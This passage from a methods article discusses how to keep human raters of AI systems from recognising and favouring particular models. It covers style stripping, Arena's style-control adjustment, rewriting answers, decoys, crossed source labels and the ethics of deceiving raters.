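*Label Effects* (2026) reports from eye-tracking that people rely heavily on source labels when they judge whether to trust something. A rater who only vaguely suspects that an answer is Claude's has no label to look at, so a d measured with labels may be too large an estimate of how much her suspicion changes her rating. It could also be too small, because people who recognise the real source may not believe a swapped label.

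The formula would also show a bias that isn't there if raters picked the better answer first and then assumed it came from their favourite system. Belief can only change close decisions, so if raters recognise a system mostly by its worst mistakes, many of their correct guesses will come in comparisons it would have lost anyway.

GDPval allows two models to be compared through their results against human professionals. A general dislike of machine-made work would lower both models' win rates, and the effect would cancel out if graders recognised both models' work equally often. But suppose d is 7 points, and graders identify one model's files as machine-made 95% of the time and the other's 65% of the time. The first model loses 6.3 points and the second loses 2.1. The 4.2-point difference is nearly as large as the 4.6-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

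## Removing the style cues before rating

Evaluators can try to restore blinding by making the outputs look alike, much as the holed cup was meant to make a sham feel real. But unlike a sham, which is supposed to lack the active ingredient, an edited answer has to keep everything that makes it good or bad. The methods below are ordered from the least editing to the most.

### Deleting names and metadata

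The lightest method is to remove anything that directly identifies the source, such as a filename, the author field in a document's properties, or a system's mention of its own name in the text, as with Grok in GDPval.

Names can also leak during live voting. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed systems and vote for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names only after the vote and ignores any later votes on that pair. Visitors can try to learn the names earlier by asking the systems who they are. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the site tightened its filter for such conversations in July 2025, and that the filter flagged fewer than 4% of votes.

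Timing can be a cue when people watch the answers appear. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a voting system in which users tended to prefer the slower answer, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign of careful thought. Evaluators can remove this cue by saving both answers and showing them at the same time.

Deleting model names from the outputs leaves every cue in the writing itself, but it does very little damage to the text. The main risk is that a careless search-and-replace will delete the same words where they don't refer to a model, such as "Claude" in an essay on Claude Monet or "Gemini" in a horoscope.

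### Common formatting

Evaluators can also show every answer in the same fonts, colours and page layout, which hides the look of each company's app. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, which compared GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenEvidence, an AI tool built for doctors.

The researchers took 620 questions that US physicians had asked OpenEvidence in June 2026, reworded them slightly and put them to all four systems. Then 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialties. They judged each pair on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, completeness and ease of checking. The researchers did not tell the physicians which systems were in the study.

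Feng and colleagues randomly assigned 100 of the physicians to see only the text of the answers and 49 to see the text with its citations. They made the version with citations secondary because the sources a system cites, and how it cites them, might reveal the vendor. The table gives OpenEvidence's margin, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

| What physicians judged | Text only (95% confidence interval) | With citations (95% confidence interval) |
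|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 (18.4 to 30.8) | 35.7 (27.8 to 43.5) |
| Clinical usefulness | 29.6 (21.5 to 37.4) | 46.2 (36.2 to 55.8) |
| Quality of sources | 38.8 (31.7 to 45.8) | 59.3 (51.0 to 67.3) |
| Completeness | 30.9 (23.0 to 38.6) | 51.6 (41.9 to 60.8) |
| Ease of checking | 26.2 (19.5 to 32.8) | 59.7 (51.2 to 67.8) |

OpenEvidence won either way, but by much more when physicians could see the citations. Some of that difference is justified, since citations make an answer easier to check. The 20.7-point rise in completeness is harder to explain, because the text was the same in both versions. Good citations may have made the whole answer look more thorough, or they may have let physicians recognize which system wrote it. Feng and colleagues do not report asking anyone to guess the system, so the study can't separate these explanations.

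Hiding the citations also made one question hard to answer. The text-only group still had to say which answer had better sources, although they could see only the occasional guideline named in the text. They gave OpenEvidence its largest text-only margin on this question, so they may have relied on their general impression of the answer.

Putting answers in the same format doesn't hide how a system writes. In the sample pair that Feng and colleagues reproduce, one answer explains its points in full sentences and the other lists blood tests in short fragments. About half the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts. With both versions pooled, these physicians favoured OpenEvidence on accuracy by 33.8 points, compared with 22.6 among those without accounts. The account holders may have recognised the tool's style, or they may just like the kind of answer it gives.

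The 22.6 points suggest that familiarity doesn't explain most of OpenEvidence's lead. But the company emailed the invitations and paid the physicians, so even those who had never used its tool may have suspected it was in the comparison. To act on that suspicion, they would still have needed some way to pick out its answers.

### Plain text

The next step is to remove headings, bullets, bold type and tables. In *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Khan (2026) asked five AI systems for concise answers in plain text and removed identifying style markers where possible. The same five systems then ranked the answers. Khan acknowledges that standardising the answers may change how the systems write.

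Evaluators can strip the formatting from finished outputs or ask the system for plain text from the start. Stripping keeps the system's own words, but a bulleted list without its bullets becomes a string of fragments, which may be as recognisable as the bullets were. Asking for plain text gives smoother prose, but raters then see a different answer from the one a user would normally get.

Word choice survives either way, and it was enough for Sun and colleagues' classifier, though people may depend on layout more than software does.

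Readers also value formatting. The answers Scale AI received from OpenAI's o3 often had none, and Scale AI showed them unchanged instead of asking for a common format. The model ranked ninth, but rose to fifth when Scale AI adjusted the votes for formatting. Some of the formatting readers like is decoration, but a nurse who needs a drug dose will find it faster in a table than in a paragraph.

### Matched length

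The length of an answer can reveal which system wrote it and can also win that system votes. In Scale AI's data, the left-hand answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the other, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. In the clinical study, GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its pairs, so a physician who knew this pattern could often have identified its answer.

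Evaluators could cut long answers, but the cut might remove a warning at the end. They could pad short answers, but that adds filler. They could also keep only pairs of answers that are about equally long, but these may come mostly from simple questions, and a system's performance on those may not predict its performance on hard ones.

GPT-5.5 led on completeness by 29.2 points when its answer was the longer of the two, and trailed by 41.4 points when its answer was shorter. Physicians may have mistaken length for coverage. But if the shorter answers did leave things out, matching the lengths would hide a fault that matters to patients.

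### One instruction for every system

Evaluators can instead give every system the same style instructions, such as to write about 150 words in a neutral tone, with no greeting or lists. Salinas and colleagues did much of this in their study of law professors. Such instructions hide layout, greetings and some of the tone. They also let each system fit its content to the format, which it can't do when someone cuts its answer afterwards.

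The systems' answers can still differ in wording and content, and some systems may follow the formatting instruction less consistently than others. If three follow it and the fourth keeps adding a heading, the heading identifies the fourth in every pair that includes it. Evaluators should therefore count each system's violations before raters see the answers.

The study then partly measures how well each system writes when given a style instruction. That is fair if customers will give the same instruction, but it can penalise a system that writes very well without one.

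### Rewriting by a third system

The method that changes the answers most is to have another AI system rewrite them all in one style. This hides tone, rhythm and recurring phrases, but it leaves the choice of facts and examples, and a trained classifier can still identify most systems from paraphrases of their answers. The rewriter should not come from a company whose systems are in the study, because it would probably change that company's answers least.

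A rewriter can drop a caveat or introduce a mistake. It can also correct a mistake, which is just as bad for comparing the systems and helps the weaker one more. If every answer comes out equally fluent, raters can no longer reward the system whose original answer was clearer.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested rewriting with AI judges. They trained small "student" models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the large models judge the students' work. The judges often favoured the students trained on their own answers. The team measured this bias by comparing a student's win rate under its "teacher", the model that wrote its training answers, with its average win rate under both judges. If a student wins 60% of comparisons judged by its teacher and 40% of those judged by the other model, the teacher's figure is 20% above the average of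 50%.

A small Qwen model then rewrote the students' answers to remove one kind of feature at a time. Here "style" means things like tone, rhythm and punctuation habits.

| Answers judged | GPT and Gemini | GPT and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

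Removing style or format reduced the bias most. Either change cut it by nearly half for the GPT and Gemini pair and by just under a quarter for the Llama and Gemini pair, while the GPT and Llama pair had little bias to remove. The differences between the effects of removing style and removing format are too small to interpret without confidence intervals. Qwen, which rewrote the answers, may also have changed more than the intended feature each time, since any rewrite adds some of the rewriter's own style.

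In a separate test against human verdicts, Li and colleagues found that their measure of the judge's bias rose slightly with paraphrasing, from 17.8 to 18.7. A correction calibrated on other data reduced it to 7.3.

These results are only indirect evidence about people, because the AI judges seem not to have recognised the answers they favoured. When Li and colleagues showed them pairs of answers and asked which came from their own student model, the judges were right between 29.8% and 52.0% of the time, no better than guessing. Their bias apparently came from a preference for a familiar style, whereas the worry about human raters is loyalty to a system they recognise. Rewriting an answer could make it less appealing to an AI judge and still leave a fan of Claude able to identify it.

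### Adjusting the votes instead of the answers

Evaluators can also leave the answers unchanged and adjust the ratings for measured features such as length, a method called style control. The research group LMSYS, which then ran Arena, introduced it on the site's leaderboard in 2024 with *Does style matter?*

Arena ranks systems with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength, β. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

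log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing, so they are zero for an even match. Leaderboards convert strengths into points. On the scale that *RSI Arena* (2026) uses for its voting study, a system with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the votes.

Style control adds a term for each of four features:

log-odds that A wins = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

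The z values measure how the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists. LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a bigger difference than 520 against 500. It then puts the features on a common scale. The γ values show how strongly votes depend on each feature and are the same for every system. LMSYS chooses the β and γ values that best fit all the votes.

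#### An example with two systems

Suppose A and B meet 1,000 times and length is the only style feature. A writes the longer answer 800 times and wins 480 of those votes (60%). B writes the longer answer 200 times, and A wins 80 of those votes (40%). Overall, A wins 56% of the votes, which is a lead of 42 Elo points.

Let z be 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is. To fit the votes, the model needs:

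(β_A − β_B) + γ = ln(60/40) = 0.41

(β_A − β_B) − γ = ln(40/60) = −0.41

The solution is γ = 0.41 and β_A − β_B = 0, so the two systems tie after style control. The longer answer won 60% of the time whichever system wrote it, and A led only because it wrote the longer answer more often.

#### The rankings in 2024 and since

In the 2024 data, length mattered far more than formatting. The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Controlling for style lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. It raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th.

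Those models are long out of date, but Arena still uses the method. According to *RSI Arena*, style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* makes the code public, so anyone with voting data can run the same adjustment. Because style affected votes differently on the search leaderboard, Arena went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model there in August 2025 while it studied why.

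The length effect also varies in strength between groups of votes. In two stages of its study, *RSI Arena* estimated the effect at 0.169 and 0.394, on either side of Arena's 2024 figure. The confidence interval for the lower estimate just includes zero.

#### Why this doesn't restore blinding

Style control estimates how people would have voted if the answers had matched in length and formatting, but it can't change what they believed when they voted.

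Suppose A and B are still equally good, but some voters recognise A by a turn of phrase and vote for it out of loyalty. A now wins 65% of the time when its answer is longer and 45% when it is shorter. The same calculation gives A a lead of 36 points after style control. The model can't separate the effect of loyalty from that of quality, because A's phrase appears whenever A does.

Adjusting for more features helps only a little. Arena's *Sentiment Control* extended the adjustment to emoji and tone, and Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the rankings while Claude 3.7 rose, so the original four features had missed something that voters responded to. But each feature has one coefficient for all systems, and a habit that voters recognise can help one system and hurt another. If voters recognise both a system they love and one they distrust by their emoji, the average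 effect of emoji may be close to zero.

Arena had begun interrupting some chats with a single system to show the user a comparison of two randomly chosen ones. In 2026 it found that systems from the same company as the earlier one had an advantage, which may reflect something closer to brand loyalty. Users may have recognised the style, preferred it, or found that it suited the conversation so far. Arena added a term to remove this advantage, but the term can't correct for loyalty in ordinary votes, where no earlier system is on record.

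The adjustment can also take away credit a system deserves. LMSYS gives the example of an answer with step-by-step reasoning, which makes it both longer and better. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applied style control to the French voting site compar:IA, warns that an adjusted score "should not be read as pure skill".

### When the style is part of the product

The main objection to removing style is that it is part of what users receive. Claude subscribers don't get its answers rewritten by Qwen, so a study of rewritten answers doesn't test the product they use. Converting Claude Opus 4.1's GDPval documents to plain text would have removed much of what graders liked about them.

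Removing style cues can also remove part of what graders are supposed to judge, and how much this matters depends on the method. Filenames can be removed without this problem, and users lose very little when outputs share a font. The problem is serious when outputs are rewritten. For slide decks, it seems to rule out removing the cues, since nobody can give two decks the same neutral design without redoing much of the work being judged.

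Ratings of the original written answers show which system people prefer as delivered, which is what a hospital needs to know when choosing a tool for its staff. Ratings of versions with the style cues removed come closer to showing which system's answers have the better content. A researcher needs these to find out whether a new model reasons better about diagnoses.

Evaluators can report results both with and without controlling for style. Feng and colleagues gave results with and without citations, and *RSI Arena* publishes its ratings with and without style control. When both versions have the same winner, as they did in the clinical study, the choice between them matters less.

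If A wins 60% of comparisons between original answers but 52% between rewritten ones, the 8-point drop could reflect a clear layout that users would value, favouritism among raters who recognised A, or damage the rewriter did to A's answers. Only the layout should count in A's favour. Evaluators can test for damage directly, but to separate the value of the layout from favouritism they need a different design, such as one that combines one system's content with another's style.

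### Checking a rewrite

Before the main study, experts who won't be rating should compare a random sample of answers with their rewrites and list every fact, number, warning or expression of doubt that the rewriter added, dropped or changed. They should treat "may cause bleeding" and "causes bleeding" as different. If an answer contains something testable, such as code or a calculation, evaluators can run both versions and check whether the results differ.

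Researchers should report the rewriter's errors separately for each system, because errors concentrated in one system's answers make the comparison unfair, while errors spread equally across systems mostly add noise.

The rewrite also has to make the systems harder to recognise. Evaluators can test this with the separate group of guessers described earlier. They should randomly assign half the guessers to see originals and the other half to see rewrites, so that nobody learns a system's habits from one version and applies them to the other.

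If 65% of guesses are right for the originals and 55% for the rewrites, the multiplier in the formula for the net shift falls from 0.30 to 0.10. A loyalty effect of 10 points would then move the result by 1 point instead of 3. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop in correct guesses, evaluators would need about 370 independent guesses for each version, or more if each person makes several.

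A trained classifier is a cheaper first test than human guessers, but a very strict one. If it can't beat chance, people probably can't either. People may still fail where the classifier succeeds, so in that case only human guessers can show whether the rewrite is worth using. If they recognise the rewrites as easily as the originals, the evaluators should go back to the originals, because the rewriting hasn't hidden the style cues and may have changed the meaning.

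## Rating designs for when raters can still recognise the system

Sometimes raters recognise a system even after its outputs have been edited to disguise it, or the editing would ruin the work they are supposed to judge. Evaluators can then try to stop recognition from affecting the scores, or measure how much it does. Researchers testing psilocybin face the same problem, and most of their safeguards have a counterpart in AI ratings.

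### Hiding which system should win

Raters who can tell two systems apart may still not know which one the researchers expect to do better. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, October 2026) describes a careful attempt to keep raters from finding out. The team, mostly from Google, trained a small Gemini model to interview psychiatric patients and compared it with the same model before training. Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients, and 15 others scored the 120 transcripts.

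The researchers told these 15 evaluators only that the study compared "two conversational clinical AI systems for psychiatric encounters". This was true but did not reveal that one system was an improved version of the other. The researchers labelled the transcripts with random codes, removed turn counts and put all the transcripts into one format. The evaluators didn't know that the transcripts came in pairs, one from each system with the same patient, and nobody scored both transcripts in a pair.

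The team also excluded evaluators who had worked on the system or had published on AI in psychiatry in the previous 24 months, since they might have strong expectations. The rest scored five practice transcripts and then spent 90 minutes on a video call agreeing on what each score meant.

The trained model scored higher in 46 of the 60 pairs. But its interviews had a median of 60 clinician turns, compared with 8 for the untrained model, so an evaluator could have told most transcripts apart by length alone. Schmidgall and colleagues checked whether the trained model's lead grew with the difference in length, and found only a weak correlation (0.18, confidence interval −0.09 to 0.43). This is some evidence that evaluators weren't simply rewarding length. It is little evidence on whether they recognised the trained model and favoured it, because they could recognise it about as easily from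 40 turns as from 90, and any favouritism would be similar in both cases.

Evaluators who had sorted the transcripts into groups would still have had to guess which group the researchers favoured, and many would probably have picked the longer, more thorough interviews. Neutral framing should work better when it is less obvious which system is the improved one.

Cicek, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Hot Seat*, hid AI's involvement from 30 experienced cardiologists by telling them that the study compared "the knowledge of twelve fellows with varying lengths of experience". In fact, five early-career cardiologists and seven AI systems from 2024 had answered the questions about heart-attack emergencies. A cardiologist edited the AI answers to match the physicians' style. ChatGPT averaged 87.4 points out of 120, the physicians 80.7 and Gemini 59.0.

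Raters who don't know that a machine took part have no reason to favour or penalise it. However, Cicek and colleagues don't describe any check on whether the evaluators believed the story. The story was also false, while the psychiatrists' instructions were only incomplete.

### Giving one system's content another's style

An active comparator makes sensations a less reliable clue to the treatment. Evaluators could similarly make style a less reliable clue to the system by rewriting system A's answers in system B's style and vice versa. Raters would then compare the two systems' content in the same style. If both answers sound like Claude, raters can't favour either one out of loyalty to Claude.

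The answers that keep their own style need rewriting too. Otherwise only the swapped answers would contain the rewriter's errors, and evaluators might mistake raters' dislike of those errors for dislike of a style. Evaluators can ask the rewriter to put A's content into A's own style, as a kind of sham rewrite.

Swapping gives a fair comparison of content, but if raters score the same content higher in one style, they may find that style clearer or they may favour the system it reminds them of. Source labels can help separate these two effects. If raters believe that both versions came from system A, any difference in their scores should come from the style itself.

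Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) combined styles and labels in this way in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, but they compared kinds of adviser rather than rival AI systems. For each of eight financial decisions, they wrote the same recommendation in the styles of an AI assistant, a professional planner and an online community. Then 285 Americans rated the advice with correct labels, wrong labels or no labels.

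People rated advice in the planner's style 0.33 standard deviations higher for clarity, reasoning and relevance than advice in the AI's style. Labelling advice as a planner's raised the same rating by 0.19 standard deviations compared with no label. The effect of style didn't clearly depend on the label, but a study this size could easily have missed a moderate difference between labels.

Three annotators who didn't know the intended styles identified them in 91.7% of judgments, so the disguises worked. They also flagged possibly important extra information in five of the eight sets, mostly in the online-community versions. ChatGPT had written the AI-style advice, while the researchers wrote the other versions by hand. Some of the planner's advantage could therefore come from human revision, a problem that a sham rewrite would avoid.

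### More systems, and a few decoys

Levy-Cooperman and colleagues gave their volunteers a list of possible drugs, most of which nobody received. Evaluators can give raters a similar list of AI systems and include every one in the study, because adding another system is easy.

Suppose system A uses a certain phrase in 60% of its answers and system B uses it in 10%. If the study contains equal numbers of answers from A and B only, an answer with the phrase has an 86% chance of coming from A. If the study also includes an equal number of answers from each of four other systems that use the phrase 30% of the time, the chance falls to 32%.

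Loewinger and colleagues point out that a longer list should also produce a wider range of expectancy within each group, which makes statistical adjustment more feasible. In a rating study, some people would score A's work while believing it was B's. But Loewinger and colleagues also warn that a long list can hide a treatment's identity without equalising expectancy. A rater who can't name a system may still think it seems poor, so the added systems should be roughly as good and as well regarded as the two being compared.

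A stronger measure would be to add decoys, which are answers that imitate a system that didn't write them, such as a little-known model's answer rewritten to sound like Claude. Raters who know that the study contains decoys have a reason to doubt their guesses about which system wrote an answer. But ratings of decoys don't help to compare A with B, so if a fifth of the outputs are decoys, a study that needs 1,000 useful ratings has to collect 1,250.

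Rating studies already often include answers from many sources. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, three cancer specialists rated answers from five AI systems, knowing only that the answers came from different systems. None reported recognising a model, which is mildly encouraging, but people may not mention a vague suspicion unless someone asks them to guess.

### Choosing raters and outcomes

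A trial can use an outcome assessor who never met the patient. In AI evaluation, the closest equivalent is a rater who doesn't know how the systems write. The psychiatric study excluded people who had published on AI, but someone who hasn't may still use Gemini every day, so evaluators should also ask potential raters whether they use the systems.

Excluding regular users changes what the result means, because people who have never used AI may value different things from the people who will buy the system. Kang compares changing the evaluators to moving a survey from New York to Jakarta, where the same work can fairly receive a different score. It may be better to recruit both regular users and people who have never used AI, decide their proportions in advance and report their results separately. If only A's users prefer A, loyalty is one possible explanation, as it was for the OpenEvidence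 account holders.

Raters shouldn't have a stake in the result either. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three physicians compared ChatGPT's answers about medicines with answers from a hospital's drug information centre. The labels were hidden, but the physicians could reliably pick out ChatGPT's answers. They had also co-authored the study, so they knew its purpose. All three preferred the hospital's answers, which may well have been better, since ChatGPT was running GPT-3.5, which is now outdated.

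The same evaluators found factual errors more often in ChatGPT's answers. That finding is easier to trust than their preferences because someone else can check it, for example by looking up a drug interaction. Evaluators should use outcomes that others can check wherever the task allows, for example by running the code or confirming that each citation exists.

Another option is to have one group of people use the system and another score the results. Morabito and colleagues had human raters score a sample of the work that people produced with AI. The raters didn't know which model each person had used or what that person had read about it.

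### Crossing the true source with the displayed label

Placebo researchers use the balanced placebo design to measure the effects of a drug and of belief in one experiment. Half the participants get the drug and half get a placebo. As *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* explains, the researchers tell half of each group the truth about what they are getting and the other half the opposite. They have mostly used this design with everyday drugs such as caffeine, nicotine and alcohol.

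For AI ratings, the evaluator shows work from systems A and B under either name. Suppose the average ratings out of ten are:

| Who did the work | Shown as A | Shown as B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| B | 6.9 | 6.3 |

The difference between the rows is the effect of the source. A's work scores 0.5 points higher than B's under either name (7.4 − 6.9 with A's name, 6.8 − 6.3 with B's). The difference between the columns is the effect of the label. Both systems' work scores 0.6 points higher with A's name than with B's (7.4 − 6.8 for A's work, 6.9 − 6.3 for B's).

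A study with correct labels would find a gap of 1.1 points (7.4 versus 6.3). More than half of that gap comes from the label. The remaining 0.5 points are the controlled direct effect, provided that each label produces the same expectancy whoever did the work.

The two effects may not simply add together. If B's work had scored 7.3 under A's name, the source effect would be 0.1 with A's label and 0.5 with B's. Reporting the average of 0.3 would hide that the gap nearly disappears when both works carry A's name. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* makes the same point about drug trials, where subtracting the placebo group's result gives the wrong drug effect if belief and the drug interact.

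The design uses ratings efficiently because every rating counts towards both effects. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 225 independent ratings in each of the four cells, or 900 in all, give a margin of error of about 0.2 points for each effect. An ordinary blinded study would need the same 900 ratings to measure the source effect alone that precisely. Testing whether the effects are additive is harder, because the margin of error for the difference between the two source effects is about 0.4 points.

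Researchers comparing people with AI have varied the labels independently of the true source. Haverals and Martin did this with literary passages. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), participants looked at real and AI-generated faces labelled as human, as AI or not at all. The same design could compare two rival chatbots, using their real names as the labels.

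#### When raters don't believe the label

A regular Claude user who sees Claude's work under ChatGPT's name may not be fooled. Suppose 40% of raters recognise the true source whenever the label is false, ignore the label and score the work as they would under its real name. The correctly labelled cells stay the same, but the other two change:

- A shown as B: 60% of 6.8 plus 40% of 7.4, or 7.04
- B shown as A: 60% of 6.9 plus 40% of 6.3, or 6.66

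The source effect now appears to be 0.74 points and the label effect only 0.36, because disbelief has caused 0.24 points of favouritism to be counted as better work. The two effects still add up to exactly 1.1, so the evaluator could not detect the error from the ratings.

The evaluator therefore has to ask raters what they suspected, starting with an open question about what the study was for, since later questions may give the answer away. In *Not so great expectations*, a study of side effects from a fake nasal spray, 17 participants (8.7%) gave answers that showed suspicion of the cover story. Only one of them was in the control group, so suspicion is worth comparing between groups. After the open question, raters should say which label they saw, who they think really did the work and how sure they are.

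If 40% disbelieved the false labels, the evaluator can divide the apparent label effect by 0.6, which recovers the true effect of 0.6 points. The source effect is then 1.1 minus 0.6, or 0.5. This correction assumes that the label would have affected the disbelievers as much as everyone else if they had believed it, and that they didn't mark the work down out of annoyance. Dropping the disbelievers would be worse, because only people who saw false labels can disbelieve them, so the remaining groups would no longer be alike.

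It is better to keep raters from detecting false labels than to correct for the effect afterwards. Someone who sees twenty memos with a mix of true and false labels may notice that "Claude" writes in two different ways, so each rater should see only a few outputs, with labels that are all correct or all swapped, as in the literary and financial studies. The face study could show each person 240 images with mixed labels because participants had no way to check where a stranger's face came from.

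False labels are most believable when raters can't recognise the systems, but ordinary blinding already works in that case. They are most useful when raters suspect which system they are rating but a label can still change their minds. If nearly all raters recognise the systems, the evaluator would also need to swap the systems' styles.

### Whether false labels are acceptable

Most sham-controlled trials withhold information without saying anything false. Patients know they may get a sham, but the researchers don't tell them which treatment they received. The balanced placebo design requires researchers to lie to half the participants, so Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, reject the argument that it is no more deceptive than withholding information. At the time, they knew of no trial that had used the design with patients.

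A false source label is also a lie, as was the story about the twelve fellows. The account of "gentle" cupping that an ethics committee approved for the fibromyalgia trial came close to being one.

Raters have less at stake than patients, because a wrong name on a memo doesn't leave anyone untreated or in more pain. But it can still harm raters. A doctor who sees a dangerous dose under the wrong system's name may avoid a good tool or trust a bad one. Raters who feel tricked may also refuse to join later studies or stop believing researchers.

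The American Psychological Association's rules, which Miller and colleagues quote, allow deception if the study is valuable enough and no honest method would work. Researchers must explain the deception by the end of data collection and let people withdraw their data. Miller and colleagues think this isn't enough, because participants never get to choose whether to join a deceptive study. They recommend stating in the consent form that researchers have deliberately misdescribed part of the study.

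A warning may make people suspicious. In one experiment that Miller and colleagues describe, researchers warned half of 68 psychology students that they might be misinformed about a jury's verdict, and the warning made no difference to their judgments. Psychology students may expect to be deceived anyway, so this is weak evidence about lawyers or doctors. A general warning should raise less suspicion than one that mentions labels. Evaluators could also give the warning to a random half of the raters and compare the two groups.

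Afterwards, each rater should get a list of the outputs that were falsely labelled, with their true sources. Telling raters only that "some labels were incorrect" would leave the doctor with the wrong idea about the dangerous dose. Kapadia and colleagues debriefed their participants at the end of the survey.

Evaluators who only want to know which system does better work can often avoid lying to raters by using neutral framing, adding more systems, swapping the systems' styles or measuring outcomes that can be checked. False labels are easiest to justify when the question is how much a system's name affects its ratings.

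### A protocol from pilot to report

These methods can be combined into one study. The order below is a proposal, although researchers have tried many of the steps separately.

The separate group of guessers described earlier first takes a recognition test. About 200 independent guesses between two systems give an 80% chance of detecting a true success rate of 60%. Evaluators can then use the net-shift formula to estimate the possible bias. At 60% correct, a loyalty effect of 7 points would shift the win rate by 1.4 points. If that shift is too small to affect the decision, ordinary blinding is enough.

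Next, the evaluators write down what they want to measure before collecting any ratings. A company that wants to know what its staff will prefer in daily use should show correct labels. A company that wants to know which system does better work when raters expect the same of both should cross the labels or, if recognition is weak, hide them. A researcher comparing only the reasoning should swap or standardise the styles. In the worked example, the first choice gives a lead of 1.1 points and the second gives 0.5, so an evaluator who chose after seeing the ratings could pick the more flattering number.

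The instructions to raters should describe the study truthfully without naming a favourite. The evaluators should screen raters for financial interests and record which AI systems each rater uses. Any raters who see false labels should form a separate, randomly assigned group, so that they can't make the others suspicious. Someone who doesn't know which system produced each output should assess the outcomes that can be checked.

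Raters answer the questions about purpose and source after their last rating. They are debriefed once everyone has finished, or earlier if they can't talk to each other.

The sensitivity analysis estimates how strong loyalty would have to be to explain the result. Suppose A wins 56% of the comparisons, and raters guess its identity correctly 60% of the time and wrongly 40%. The index is then 0.2, so it would take a loyalty effect of 30 points to put A 6 points above an even split, far more than the roughly 7 points in the literary study. If raters had guessed correctly 90% of the time, the index would be 0.8 and a loyalty effect of 7.5 points would be enough. This calculation calls for the same caution as the formula it uses.

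The report should include the exact instructions to raters, every change made to the outputs, the table of raters' guesses, and separate results for regular users and other raters. It should also disclose who paid for the study and whether the evaluators built any of the systems.

| Step | Main extra cost | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition test by separate experts | About 200 guesses | Proposed |
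| Neutral framing and screening | Little money, but a smaller pool of raters | Tried by Schmidgall and colleagues |
| Swapped styles | Rewriting and checking every output | Tried for kinds of adviser by Kapadia and colleagues, proposed for rival AI systems |
| Several sources | More outputs to collect and rate | Tried by Cicek and colleagues |
| Decoys | 25% more ratings if a fifth of outputs are decoys | Proposed |
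| Crossed labels | Ethical review and debriefing | Tried for humans and AI by Haverals and Martin, proposed for rival AI systems |
| Identifying the source | A few minutes per rater | Tried by Krichevsky and colleagues |
| Sensitivity analysis | A few hours of analysis | Proposed |

Neutral framing, the guess questions and the sensitivity analysis are within a small team's budget because they add almost nothing to the cost of the ratings. Swapping styles costs the most because experts have to check every rewrite. It makes sense for short written answers when a close result matters, but hardly for a set of 40-page reports.
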